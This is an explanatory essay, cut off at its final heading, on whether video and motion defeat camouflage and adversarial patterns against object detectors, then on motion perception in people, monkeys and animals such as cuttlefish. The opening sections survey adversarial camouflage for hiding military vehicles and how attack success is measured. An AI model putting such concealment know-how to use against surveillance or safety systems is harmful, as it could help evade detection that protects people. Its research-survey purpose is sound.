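# Camouflage and adversarial patterns against video perception: does motion across frames defeat them?

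## Kinds of camouflage and how machines process video

Camouflage is any colouring, covering or shape that makes an object harder to find or recognise. For most of its history it had to work against animals and people. Today it often has to work against a detector, a computer model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Detectors on traffic cameras, cars and drones receive video rather than single photographs. An insect that matches the leaf beneath it can become visible when it walks. Having many frames of an object may likewise make a detector harder to fool, depending on why it missed the object to begin with and how it uses the extra frames.

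### Three ways to miss a truck

Take an army truck on a road beside a wood, and suppose that its crew can paint it in any of three ways.

Background matching is camouflage that makes an object look like its surroundings, such as a truck painted in the greens and browns of the trees behind it. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning in Concealed Dense Prediction*, a review of computer methods for finding hidden things, call it the most common and most studied form of concealment in animals. Someone glancing at a photograph of the truck may miss it at first, then find it by a wheel or a shadow. The truck is hard for a detector to find for much the same reason. Its colour and texture continue into the trees and little marks its outline, so the detector returns either no bounding box or one with very low confidence.

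The crew might instead paint the truck in thick black and white stripes. Any person would spot it at once, but a detector may miss it or call it something else because the labelled images it learned from (its training data) included no striped trucks. Russian crews in occupied Ukraine have done this. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a 2026 news report, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they look unlike anything in the training images. He expects each paint scheme to work only briefly, since the other side can retrain on pictures of striped trucks, and the crews can then repaint. The report gives no measurement of how well the stripes work.

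Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how correctly it names objects and how tightly it boxes them, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The vehicles were mostly still in plain view, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart, not locating them. When a quarter of the training images had synthetic camouflage, the score rose to 69.9.

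That is good evidence that unfamiliar appearance hurts detection, though foliage and nets also cover parts of the vehicle. Training on images with black bars drawn across them, which teaches the detector about covered parts but not about camouflage, was enough to bring the score to 62.6. The multi-spectral covers are most like paint because they change the surface and leave the shape largely intact. With these covers, the untrained detector lost only about 11 points, based on 69 images of four vehicle types.

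Striped camouflage can also be confused with motion dazzle, the use of markings to make an observer misjudge movement. Navies painted ships in bold patterns during the First World War, and Digi24's *Rusia folosește un camuflaj inventat în Primul Război Mondial* recounts that the aim was to make the enemy misjudge a ship's speed, distance and direction, not to hide it. The claim about the zebra trucks concerns how a detector processes a single still frame, so it could be true even if motion dazzle doesn't work, and vice versa.

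The third option is an adversarial pattern, which software computes by optimisation, repeatedly changing the pattern in whatever direction lowers a detector's confidence. An adversarial patch confines the pattern to a flat printed area, whereas full-surface camouflage, as in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole vehicle so that it works from many sides. A person sees a truck with odd blotches, but the detector may detect nothing, even when the truck is large and sharp in the middle of the frame.

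Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimised patterns with random ones in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, using clothing fitted with insulating squares and a thermal camera. Squares in random positions hid the wearer at a rate of 26.5 per cent indoors and 23.0 per cent outdoors. Squares in optimised positions raised those rates to 80.1 and 76.9 per cent. An odd appearance alone therefore has some effect, but most of the effect came from the arrangement of the squares.

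One truck can combine these kinds of camouflage. *VFACamou* (2026) describes adversarial patterns as easy for people to notice, and aims to fool human observers as well as detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles a vehicle to suit its surroundings while also lowering the detector's performance, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts the optimisation to a fixed camouflage palette. Constraints like these usually weaken the attack. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that textures free of practical constraints worked very well, and that constrained ones were easier to apply but less effective.

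### From frame to decision

Suppose the truck takes four seconds to cross the view of a camera that records 30 frames a second. That makes 120 frames.

In the simplest design, the detector processes each frame separately and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, such as 0.5. A truck that scores 0.45 is discarded just like one that scores 0.02, so an attacker only needs to push the truck's score below the threshold.

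The surviving boxes go to a tracker, software that links detections of the same object across successive frames. It predicts the truck's next position from the last few and looks for a box near there. It can keep the track going if the detector misses the truck for a few frames, and it typically waits for several detections before starting a track.

The last step is a decision. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested a driving system in which the tracker passes its objects to a planner, which chooses a path and speed, and then to a controller that steers and brakes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes surveillance systems in which a detection may start a recording or an alert and the tracker gathers evidence of identity over dozens of frames. A human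 can also make the decision. According to RFE/RL, the operator of a Hornet attack drone reportedly selects an object that software may have flagged. In that case, the stripes have to keep the software from flagging the truck, because an operator who looks at it will know what it is.

### Using several frames

Temporal aggregation is the general term for combining information from several frames, before or after a decision. It covers four different procedures, and the green truck, the striped truck and the adversarial truck fare differently under each.

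A video-language model, which answers questions about video frames in text, may work from only a few frames. If eight frames are spread evenly over a one-minute clip, they are 7.5 seconds apart, and a truck could cross the whole view in that time. Having several frames gives the model more chances to see an object from a favourable angle, but very little information about movement, because frames that far apart don't show how anything got from one place to another.

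Another procedure is to pool features across frames. A neural network turns each frame into a grid of numbers, called features, that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. A model can combine the features of neighbouring frames before detecting objects, so that faint evidence in ten frames adds up to a confident detection. This should help when the interference varies from frame to frame, as with glare or a passing branch, but less when the same pattern weakens the features in every frame. Liu and colleagues optimise for that kind of weakening. Their method lowers the detector's final score and also lowers and flattens the network's internal responses over the vehicle.

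A tracker links detections into tracks after the detector has processed each frame. It can fill gaps in a series of detections, but it cannot track a truck that the detector never finds.

The remaining procedure is to estimate motion directly, usually as optical flow, which represents how far and in which direction each pixel moved between two frames. When the green truck drives left past still trees, the flow contains a truck-shaped patch of leftward movement, however well the paint matches. Vision scientists model motion-sensitive neurons with a related quantity called motion energy, and they call the grouping of things that move together common fate. Zhao and colleagues report that optical flow has become the dominant motion cue in software for finding camouflaged animals in video.

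Flow has two limits. A drone's camera moves too, so the entire image flows and the truck stands out only if its motion differs from that of its surroundings. Flow also shows that something is moving, but not what it is. That may be all the system was missing for the green truck, but it helps much less with a striped truck on a road full of civilian lorries, where the difficulty is identifying the vehicle.

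### Counting hits and misses

Researchers usually count the truck as detected when the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000. The IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75.

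The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the attack has its intended effect. If the painted truck appears in 200 frames and the detector misses it in 150, the rate per frame is 75 per cent. The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence drops below 50 per cent, so a well-placed box with 60 per cent confidence is a failed attack. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the same box would count as a success, so rates computed with different thresholds need some care to compare.

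An attack's success rate also has to be compared with how often the detector misses the same object without the pattern. The strongest attack that Wang and colleagues measured, a pattern on a stop sign, hid the sign from an older detector in 71.2 per cent of frames on average over distances from 4 to 45 metres. But beyond 20 metres that detector never found the sign even without the pattern. Averaging their figures for the clean sign over the same nine distance bands gives a miss rate of about 66 per cent, so most of the 71.2 per cent is due to distance rather than the pattern.

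Then there is the gap between a frame and an encounter, meaning one whole pass of the object through the camera's view. Imagine two attacks, each filmed in four videos of 100 frames:

| | Frames with the truck missed, by video | Rate per frame | Videos in which the detector never finds the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 75% | 3 of 4 |
| Attack B | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75% | 0 of 4 |

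*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) reports results both by frame and by video. Its sequence-level attack success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses the person, averaged over the videos. Its non-detection rate counts only videos in which the detector misses the person in every frame.

The gap widens with the length of the encounter. If frames were independent, an attack that hides the truck in 95 per cent of frames would keep it hidden for 60 frames in a row in under 5 per cent of encounters (0.95 to the power of 60). At 98 per cent per frame, the chance is about 30 per cent. The true chance is usually higher, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view and the detector's misses come in runs.

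The success rate that matters depends on the system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign readers commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from these readers, an attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. A stray detection is less likely to defeat an attack on a tracker that needs several detections in a row. An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole system does, and the rate of such success can be far from the rate per frame. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the car still stopped every time despite the 71.2 per cent attack on its stop sign.

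### What researchers expect motion to do

Four groups of researchers have different expectations of motion, partly because they study different kinds of concealment.

Vision scientists and developers of camouflage-detection models think that movement reveals hidden objects. Zhao and colleagues describe movement as the key limitation of concealment, because an object that blends in perfectly while still can become visible as soon as it moves.

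Biologists who study concealment in motion point out that animals have to move and many survive it. Some markings may make a predator misjudge its prey's speed or path, and an animal is hard to single out when it moves with a group of similar animals.

Researchers who design physical attacks hold that a good enough adversarial pattern works from frame to frame, because they optimise it in advance over many viewpoints and distances. *FCA* (2021) was an early example, with a pattern covering a whole car. Liu and colleagues now test their pattern from all sides of the vehicle, at distances from 5 to 40 metres.

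Security researchers who test whole systems, including Wang and colleagues and Dela Cruz and colleagues, argue that fooling a detector in most frames may achieve little if a tracker retains detections from the others. According to *ControlLoc* (2024), an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of at least 98 per cent across 60 consecutive frames, which existing attacks struggle to reach.

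## Why movement gives a camouflaged object away

Background matching makes a truck hard to distinguish from the trees behind it in a single photograph. But when the truck moves, its pattern moves with it, while the pattern of the trees stays where it is. Matching the colours more closely does not reduce this difference in motion.

### Finding an object in random pixels

In a simple example, a row has 16 pixels, each black or white at random. Six neighbouring pixels belong to an object whose surface is also random black and white. Between two frames, the object moves one pixel to the right while the background stays still.

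| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | ■ | □ | □ | ■ | □ | □ | ■ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ |
| Frame 2 | ■ | □ | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ |
| Changed | | | | | | × | × | | × | × | × | × | | | | |

The object can be detected only by comparing the two frames, because within each frame a pixel is as likely to be black inside the object as outside it. Six pixels changed, all between pixels 6 and 12, which is the stretch the object covered in one frame or the other. Pixel 8 is also in that stretch but stayed black because two neighbouring pixels of the object are both black. In a much longer row, about half the pixels in the object's path would change, and none outside it would.

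Changed pixels alone don't show that anything moved, since a flickering light would change them too. We can test for movement by shifting frame 1 one pixel to the right and comparing it with frame 2 again. Pixels 7 to 12 now all match. If those pixels were unrelated, the chance of all six matching would be 1 in 64. Of the nine other pixels that can be compared, only two match.

One of those two is pixel 13, right beside the object. It is black in both frames, which fits both a moving object and a still background, so the object's right-hand edge is uncertain by a pixel. If pixel 13 belonged to the object, its black would move to pixel 14 in a third frame, but pixel 14 stays white, so pixel 13 must be background. Extra frames also make accidental matches rarer. With two steps of movement, the chance of a full match falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4,096.

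If the camera is on a drone, its movement might shift the whole background three pixels to the left between frames. The object, still moving one pixel to the right against the background, then shifts two pixels to the left. About half the pixels change, so a list of changed pixels doesn't reveal the object. Sliding still works, because the software finds the shift that matches most of the row (three pixels to the left) and undoes it, which leaves the object as a short stretch that is out of place by one pixel.

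A camouflaged object's motion relative to the background in the image gives it away. If the drone's camera follows the truck, the truck stays in the centre of the image while the trees move past, but the difference between their motions doesn't change.

### Common fate

People can find an object in moving noise through common fate, the grouping of things that move together. Gestalt psychologists described this effect in the early twentieth century, and it works on textures the viewer has never seen. Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) cite two demonstrations in *Object segmentation from common fate*. In 1973, Gunnar Johansson showed that people can perceive a living thing in motion from just a few moving dots. More recently, Sophia Robert and colleagues turned videos of animals and objects into random-dot videos, and people could still classify what was in them even though each single frame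 looked like noise.

Tangemann and colleagues tested a more demanding ability, extracting an outline from motion alone. Twelve people watched one-second random-dot videos in which a hidden shape crossed the centre of the screen. After each video, they saw two shapes and chose the one that had gone by. They did 20 practice trials and then 500 test trials. Because the two options appeared only afterwards, participants had to separate the shape from its surroundings and remember it before they could compare. Only dots that fell inside one of the two shapes but not the other could help them choose, so the researchers measured difficulty by the number of such dots. Participants chose the correct shape clearly more often than they would have by chance.

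### Motion as a slant in space and time

Sliding one frame over another means trying every possible shift. Motion-energy models avoid this by treating the video as a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. If successive frames of the pixel row are stacked with the latest at the bottom, each background pixel forms a vertical line and each pixel of the object forms a diagonal one. The faster the object moves, the more the diagonal leans, whatever the colours along it. The models can therefore detect motion by finding slanted lines.

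The same idea has an exact form. Any texture is a sum of gratings, which are regular waves of light and dark stripes. Let ω_x and ω_y stand for how tightly a grating's stripes are packed horizontally and vertically, and let the texture move at v_x pixels per frame horizontally and v_y vertically. The brightness of one grating at position (x, y) and time t is then

cos(ω_x(x − v_x t) + ω_y(y − v_y t)) = cos(ω_x x + ω_y y − (v_x ω_x + v_y ω_y)t).

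The number that multiplies t is the temporal frequency ω_t, which is how fast a single fixed pixel flickers as the stripes pass over it. So

ω_t = −(v_x ω_x + v_y ω_y).

For a given velocity, this equation describes a plane through the origin of a space with axes ω_x, ω_y and ω_t. Every grating in the moving texture lies on that plane. Suppose a truck painted with some stripes 20 pixels apart and others 10 pixels apart moves right at 2 pixels per frame. The wide stripes make a pixel flicker once every 10 frames and the narrow ones once every 5, so both have the same ratio of flicker rate to stripe density. Repainting the truck changes which points on the plane carry energy, but it can't move that energy off the plane. The still background lies on a different plane, ω_t = 0.

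A filter tuned to motion is a small template of positive and negative bands, slanted in space and time. Multiplying the template by a piece of the video and adding up the result gives a large number when the pattern in the video has the same slant. But the number swings between positive and negative as light and dark stripes move past, passing through zero each time. A model that Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985 solves this with pairs of filters that have the same slant but whose bands are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If one filter's output is A cos φ, where φ is the position of the stripes, the other's is A sin φ. Squaring the two outputs and adding them gives A²(cos² φ + sin² φ) = A², which doesn't depend on φ. This sum, called the motion energy, stays steady while the pattern passes and is the same for black stripes on white as for white on black.

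It still depends on contrast, because A is larger for bold stripes than for faint ones. Later models therefore normalise each response, dividing it by the combined response of many filters. Tangemann and colleagues used a motion-energy model to outline a moving object in random-dot videos, and it reached an average IoU of 0.600. When they removed the normalisation steps and retrained the part that draws the outline, the IoU fell to 0.018. Normalisation doesn't help with a perfectly uniform surface, because a filter that covers only plain grey has nothing to respond to.

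### Settling ambiguous motion

Each filter covers a small window and responds most strongly to stripes of one orientation, so its measurement of motion is ambiguous. If a long vertical edge slides past a small window, an observer can tell how fast it moves sideways but not whether it is also moving up or down, because a vertical edge looks the same after sliding along its own length. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem.

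Two edges of different orientation are enough to determine the truck's velocity. Suppose a vertical edge appears to move right at 2 pixels per frame, so v_x = 2 but v_y is unknown. A slanted edge, whose perpendicular points 0.6 right and 0.8 up, appears to move along that perpendicular at 2 pixels per frame, so 0.6v_x + 0.8v_y = 2. The only velocity that satisfies both conditions is v_x = 2 and v_y = 1. This method is called the intersection of constraints.

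Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger's 1998 model of how neurons respond in area MT, a region of the primate brain important for motion, uses this method in its second stage. In the equation above, a grating of one orientation gives a single point, which many planes pass through, but several orientations give several points, and only one plane passes through them all. Each second-stage unit has a preferred velocity and combines the first-stage filters according to how well they fit that velocity's plane, and the unit with the best fit responds most.

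Tangemann and colleagues tested this model, which analyses nine frames at a time at five levels of detail. Removing the second stage raised its IoU slightly on ordinary videos, from 0.759 to 0.770, but lowered it on random dots from 0.600 to 0.451. Combining the filters seems to matter most when appearance doesn't help. In the shape test, the full model did as well as the best of the twelve participants, which none of the study's optical-flow networks did, even though its filter settings date from 1998 and were chosen to fit single neurons. This doesn't prove that people use the same method, since different methods can reach the same score.

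### Camouflage-breaking motion in the monkey brain

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. In *Breaking cover*, Yin, Gong and colleagues (2015) showed nine anaesthetised macaques bands of random noise drifting over a still background of the same noise, so that the bands vanished whenever the drift stopped. A camera recorded tiny changes in the light reflected from the surface of V1, V2 and V4, three early visual areas of the brain. These changes indicate how active each patch of neurons is. Many neurons in these areas respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation, and neurons that respond to similar orientations are grouped in patches.

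The response depended on speed. When the noise drifted at 1 degree of visual angle per second, it activated the same patches as striped gratings moving in the same direction. It also activated patches in V2 that prefer one direction of movement, in the same places as moving dots did. When the noise drifted at 7 degrees per second, it activated patches that prefer edges parallel to the movement, a shift of about 90 degrees in preferred orientation. The visual system adds up light over a short interval, so a fast speck smears into a line along its path, a signal Yin and colleagues call a motion streak. A streak shows the line along which something is moving, but not which way along it.

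A simulation with motion-energy filters reproduced the pattern at both speeds, including the reversal. So filters like those in the equations account for how these areas respond to camouflaged movement, without a separate mechanism for each speed.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether these areas were responding to the movement of the noise or to the outline of the bands. The response was almost the same for horizontal and vertical bands when the noise moved the same way, but it differed greatly when the bands stayed the same and the noise changed direction. At this early stage, then, the brain mainly registers that the texture is moving and in which direction, and much less about the object's shape.

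This fits the experience of noticing a movement in the grass before recognising the animal. But the monkeys were unconscious and had no task, so the experiment did not measure how long recognition takes. The camera also averages over many neurons and could easily miss a minority that respond to outlines. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 31 of 143 active neurons in V1 preferred the same orientation whether a bar was defined by texture or by brightness. They expect later visual areas to do most of the shape processing.

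Camouflage still had some effect when the patterns moved. At 7 degrees per second, the noise produced responses only about half as strong as the gratings did, and at 1 degree per second the responses were weaker still. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is why a camouflaged animal can be hard to see even while it moves. But the gratings also had finer stripes than the noise bands, so camouflage may not explain the whole difference.

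### Noticing something and knowing what it is

People find an object on a screen more easily when it moves. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Effect of Target Motion on Visual Detection* (1971), Dugas and Petersen had seven people look for an artificial target on a television display, with several backgrounds and two speeds of movement. A moving target was 2 to 8 times as easy to find as a still one. The factor was about 4 against an aerial photograph of wooded country, the background most like the view from a drone. The effect is large, although the study had few observers and used an electronically generated spot rather than a real object such as a truck.

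Hall, Cuthill and colleagues (2013), in *Camouflage, detection and identification of moving targets*, divided a predator's task into detecting, identifying and capturing prey. People played the predator on a computer. With still targets, the best of seven camouflage strategies were background matching and disruptive patterns, which break up an object's outline. In the second experiment, a single target moved over a still background, and no type of camouflage prevented detection or capture. This is strong evidence that movement gives a camouflaged object away, since even the patterns that had worked best on still targets gave no protection.

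The third experiment added other objects that resembled the target. Camouflage still did not slow detection or capture, but it made the target harder to identify, and the details of the pattern made little difference. Hall and her co-authors concluded that motion does not entirely break camouflage. An observer can notice movement at once but take longer to work out which of several moving objects is the target.

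Hall, Baddeley and colleagues (2017) measured how much camouflage slows people in identifying a moving object in *Camouflaging moving objects*. Ten people looked for an ellipse among 5 or 10 circles, all moving at 4 degrees per second over a still background, and pressed a key to report whether the ellipse was upright or on its side. When the objects and background had matching patterns, answers took 0.25 seconds longer than with patterned objects on a plain background, and 0.28 seconds longer than with plain objects on a patterned one. Having 10 circles instead of 5 added a similar 0.22 seconds, or about 20 per cent. Another ten people did an easier version with a longer, thinner ellipse, and matching patterns slowed them too.

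These are delays rather than failures. The analysis included only participants who answered at least 90 per cent of trials correctly, and they could look for as long as they liked. In a further experiment, Hall and colleagues limited the viewing time to as little as 0.2 seconds. With so little time, matching the background and the other objects protected the target even when its shape was quite different from theirs. A delay of a quarter of a second may save an animal from a predator that is already striking, but it matters much less when a camera has the truck in view for four seconds.

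Movement can also help with identification. In the random-dot experiments, people recognised shapes, animals and objects from motion alone. How much movement helps probably depends on what the observer has to tell apart. Tangemann and colleagues' participants watched a single moving shape and then chose between two clear pictures, whereas Hall and colleagues' participants had to pick out a slightly squashed circle from a crowd of moving circles. Motion separates an object from its background very well, but if every candidate is moving, the observer has to rely on finer details of shape, which camouflage makes harder to see.

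For a machine, noticing corresponds to an alert that something in the wood has moved, and identifying corresponds to the label "truck". The evidence that motion defeats background matching is much stronger for the alert than for the label. Even a study of deceptive markings, *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* (Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues, 2011), calls movement "the enemy of camouflage" and describes motion dazzle as something navies turned to because they could not hide a moving ship.

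### When the object stays still

If neither the truck nor the camera moves, every frame is the same apart from sensor noise. The spectra of the truck and the trees both lie on the plane ω_t = 0, so extra frames add no motion that could separate them. Averaging the frames can reduce the noise, but the truck will still match the trees.

A moving truck can produce very little motion in the image by driving along the camera's line of sight. Suppose an object 1 metre wide covers 1,000 pixels at a distance of 1 metre, and proportionally fewer further away. A truck 500 metres away that crosses the view at 10 metres per second moves 20 pixels in a second. If the same truck, which is 2.5 metres wide, drives straight at the camera, its image widens in that second from 5 pixels to about 5.1.

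When a camouflaged truck stops, motion no longer gives it away, but an observer who saw it move may remember where it was. Whether they do depends partly on how directly they were looking at it. Smart, Cuthill and Scott-Samuel accept that motion generally breaks camouflage, but their paper *In the corner of the eye* examines movement at the edge of the visual field, where an observer may notice a movement without being able to locate the target once it has stopped.

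If the truck is parked and the camera moves, the only motion signal is parallax, the tendency of near things to shift more than far ones. Suppose a drone with the same camera flies 1 metre sideways. A truck 50 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and trees 5 metres behind it shift by 18.2, a difference of 1.8 pixels. If the crew parks the truck 1 metre in front of the trees, the difference drops to 0.4 pixels, and the drone has to fly farther to make it visible. Parallax also separates every trunk and bush from whatever stands behind it, so in a wood the truck's outline is one among hundreds of outlines of stationary objects.

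## How moving animals stay hidden or are misjudged

Unlike a parked truck, an animal can't stay still for as long as it needs to hide, because it has to move to find food and mates. Its movement can alert a predator, but to catch it the predator must notice the movement, recognize it as prey, judge where the prey will be when it strikes, and keep following the same animal if others are moving nearby. Biologists have found or proposed ways that animals disrupt each of these steps.

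### Moving without standing out

An animal can stay hidden by moving like its surroundings. *Stealth and deception* (Santon, Troscianko and colleagues, 2025) reports that vine snakes and stick insects sway like wind-blown plants as they move. The evidence isn't settled. The paper also cites a 2018 reanalysis that interprets the stick insects' swaying as a way of keeping their posture in wind.

Moving vegetation seems to make people worse at judging movement. Hollie Carter, Julie Harris and Justin Ales showed people short videos of a small target crossing either a windy forest or a plain grey screen, and asked them to click to show which way it was heading. Answers varied more against the forest. Zigzag and wavy paths also caused larger errors than straight or stop-start ones. Their summary, in Lovell and Sharman's *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting* (2024), gives no effect sizes.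 The forest was also both cluttered and moving, so the comparison can't separate the effects of clutter and motion.

A predator can also choose a path along which it seems to stay still. If a flying hunter stays on the straight line between its prey and a bush, the prey always sees it in front of that bush, so it doesn't appear to move across the background. If the prey flies 1 metre to the right when the hunter is halfway between it and the bush, the hunter has to move half a metre to the right to stay on the line. Santon and colleagues list hoverflies, dragonflies and falcons among the animals that can do this. But the hunter still looks bigger as it gets closer, and its apparent size doubles between 4 metres and 2, whatever path it takes.

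Speed can hide a pattern. When stripes pass too quickly for an eye to follow, black and white blend into grey, an effect called flicker fusion. In *Motion dazzle and the effects of target patterning on capture success*, Hughes, Troscianko and Stevens (2014) used moving targets whose stripes flickered 41.6 times a second. Jumping spiders can see flicker only up to about 40 times a second, and Santon and colleagues put the limit for crabs at about 60. By these figures, the same target would look grey to the spider but striped to the crab.

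In *Background matching can reduce responsiveness of jumping spiders to stimuli in motion*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested whether matching the background still helps conceal a moving object. They placed each spider in a clear chamber 7 centimetres from a tablet. A rectangle about as long as a jumping spider then crossed the screen in 0.25 to 1.5 seconds. It was either black on white or a piece of a tree-bark photograph moving over the same bark. The comparison included 70 spiders of five species, each of which had responded to at least half of the large black rectangles. They responded significantly less to the bark rectangle than to the black one. Faster rectangles also drew weaker responses on both backgrounds.

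These were real predators, and camouflage still made a difference while the object moved. But a black rectangle on a white screen is about as conspicuous as an object can be, and the white screen was also nearly seven times as bright as the bark. Tan and colleagues tested no stationary rectangles, so we can't tell from their results how much protection the bark pattern lost by moving. The researchers suggest that matching helps most at high speed, but their best-fitting statistical model had no interaction between speed and background.

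People in the 2013 experiments by Hall, Cuthill and others detected a single moving target whatever its camouflage. Eyesight may be one reason for the difference, since Tan and colleagues think the spiders may have trouble resolving the texture of bark. If an eye blurs that texture into an even tone, the rectangle is grey moving over grey, and motion-energy filters have little to respond to. A distant truck could be hard to detect with a low-resolution camera for the same reason.

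### Covering up an approach

The broadclub cuttlefish hunts crabs, whose vision is fairly coarse but very sensitive to looming, the outward spread of an image as something approaches. About a metre from its prey, the cuttlefish turns its head white, points six arms forward in a cone and spreads the other two sideways. It then sends dark stripes down its head and arms until it strikes.

Santon and colleagues tested the effect of such stripes on 55 shore crabs. They held each crab above a floating ball, on which it could walk in place, and showed it an ellipse that grew for 10 seconds. The ellipse was plain, had still stripes or had stripes moving downwards. An observer who did not know which version was on the screen recorded whether the crab froze, sped up, tucked in its legs or raised its claws. At high contrast, crabs reacted less often to the ellipse with moving stripes than to either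 of the other versions, so the stripes' movement had an effect beyond their presence.

To estimate the motion signal that reached the crabs, the researchers blurred their videos to match crab eyesight and ran them through a model that compares neighbouring points in successive frames. They then scored how well the local movements lined up, from 0 if the movements cancel out to 1 if everything moves in the same direction. A plain growing ellipse scored 0 because its edges spread in all directions. With still stripes it scored 0.09, and with moving stripes it scored 0.92.

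The pattern was similar in wild cuttlefish. Santon and colleagues filmed 16 hunts from close to the crab's viewpoint. In eight, the cuttlefish displayed stripes, and in the other eight it took up the same posture but turned olive green. The average score was 0.56 with stripes and 0.09 without. The net motion signal was about nine times as strong with stripes, but upward and downward movements cancel in that measure, so the crab did not necessarily see nine times as much movement. The stripes replaced a mixture of upward and downward motion with a strong downward flow, which crabs have no reason to associate with an attack.

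In another 28 filmed hunts, by at least 17 animals, cuttlefish that approached faster also moved their stripes faster. The stripes moved at an average rate of 2.2 a second, and an extra 5.9 centimetres per second of approach speed was associated with an extra 0.5 stripes a second. A display that masks looming should behave like this, because looming grows stronger with speed.

The crabs' behaviour, the model and the field recordings are consistent, which is good evidence that a moving animal can disguise what its movement means. They don't show that the cuttlefish becomes hard to notice, and a system that raised an alert at any movement would probably detect it easily. The laboratory crabs were a British species that was unlikely to have seen the display before. Crabs that live alongside these cuttlefish may have evolved some defence, and the recordings don't show whether the cuttlefish hunt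 more successfully when striped than when green.

### Hitting a striped target

Motion dazzle would help an animal later, when a predator has already seen it and is taking aim. Stevens, Searle and colleagues (2011), in *Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses*, tested this with 166 people and a touchscreen game. Players had a minute to touch as many targets of one type as they could. Each target was 2 centimetres long, and in the moving versions of the game it travelled at 25 centimetres per second and kept changing direction. All the targets except the white one had the same average brightness as the background. Sixty people played the first moving version and 18 played with the same targets standing still:

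| Target | Moving | Still |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | Caught most often | Caught most often |
| Striped | Caught less often than camouflage patterns | Caught more often than grey |
| Camouflage patterns | Caught more often than stripes | Caught least often |
| Plain grey | Caught less often than the patterned targets as a group | Caught more often than camouflage patterns |

The stripes helped moving targets and harmed still ones, as the dazzle hypothesis predicts. But moving grey targets did at least as well as moving striped ones. In another game with 64 players and a more complex background, people caught striped and camouflaged targets about equally often, although they missed the striped ones more. They also caught low-contrast patterns less often than high-contrast ones, which fits poorly with a hypothesis based on bold markings. Across the experiments, appearance generally made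 less difference to moving targets than to still ones.

Hughes and colleagues gave their 80 players less time. A target emerged from behind a disc and travelled in a straight line to the edge of a circular arena, taking about 0.6 seconds from the centre. Each player made 140 attempts at seven types of target. Striped targets were no harder to hit than plain grey ones or grey ones with a white edge. White targets, those with a central spot and those cut from the background image were easier. By the study's estimates, a player who hit striped targets half the time would hit white ones about 57 per cent of the time, spotted ones 55 per cent and background samples 54 per cent.

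The differences are small, but the spotted target suggests a cause. A spot or blotch in the middle gives the eye something to track, whereas each stripe looks like its neighbour. Suppose stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the target moves 8 pixels forward between two frames. Each stripe lands 2 pixels short of where the next one was, so the pattern appears to have moved 2 pixels backwards, which is known as the wagon-wheel effect. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Martin How and Johannes Zanker in which zebra stripes produced more false direction signals than an unpatterned horse, possibly because of this effect and the aperture problem. Scientists disagree about whether the wagon-wheel effect occurs in natural viewing. It does occur in video, because video consists of separate frames, and Santon and colleagues filmed at 240 frames a second to keep it out of their model.

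Experiments have given conflicting results on whether patterns change how fast a target appears to move. Scott-Samuel and colleagues found that bold zigzags and checks made a target look slower, but stripes had no significant effect. In a 2013 study by Bettina von Helversen and others, striped targets looked faster than black ones and were no harder to hit, and perhaps easier. That study used a game in which the targets always took the same path and vanished before the player struck. Hughes and colleagues think this predictability may explain part of the disagreement. Overall, the evidence that trackable markings help an attacker is stronger than the evidence that stripes offer any special protection.

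All these players were people, many of them students, who tapped or steered at shapes on a screen. Stevens and colleagues used people partly for convenience and ethical reasons, and partly because dazzle is so closely linked with naval camouflage. They note that pigeons and people give similar rankings of how closely different hoverflies resemble wasps, which suggests that some findings carry over to other animals. In a 2015 study by Liisa Hämäläinen and others, cited by Tan and colleagues, birds found moving patterned prey harder to catch. Still, a bird or a crab may blend stripes that a person sees separately, or the reverse, and tapping a screen is a poor substitute for chasing prey. The games can show that a pattern interferes with aiming in human vision, but they can't establish whether stripes save zebras from lions.

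### The dazzle ships

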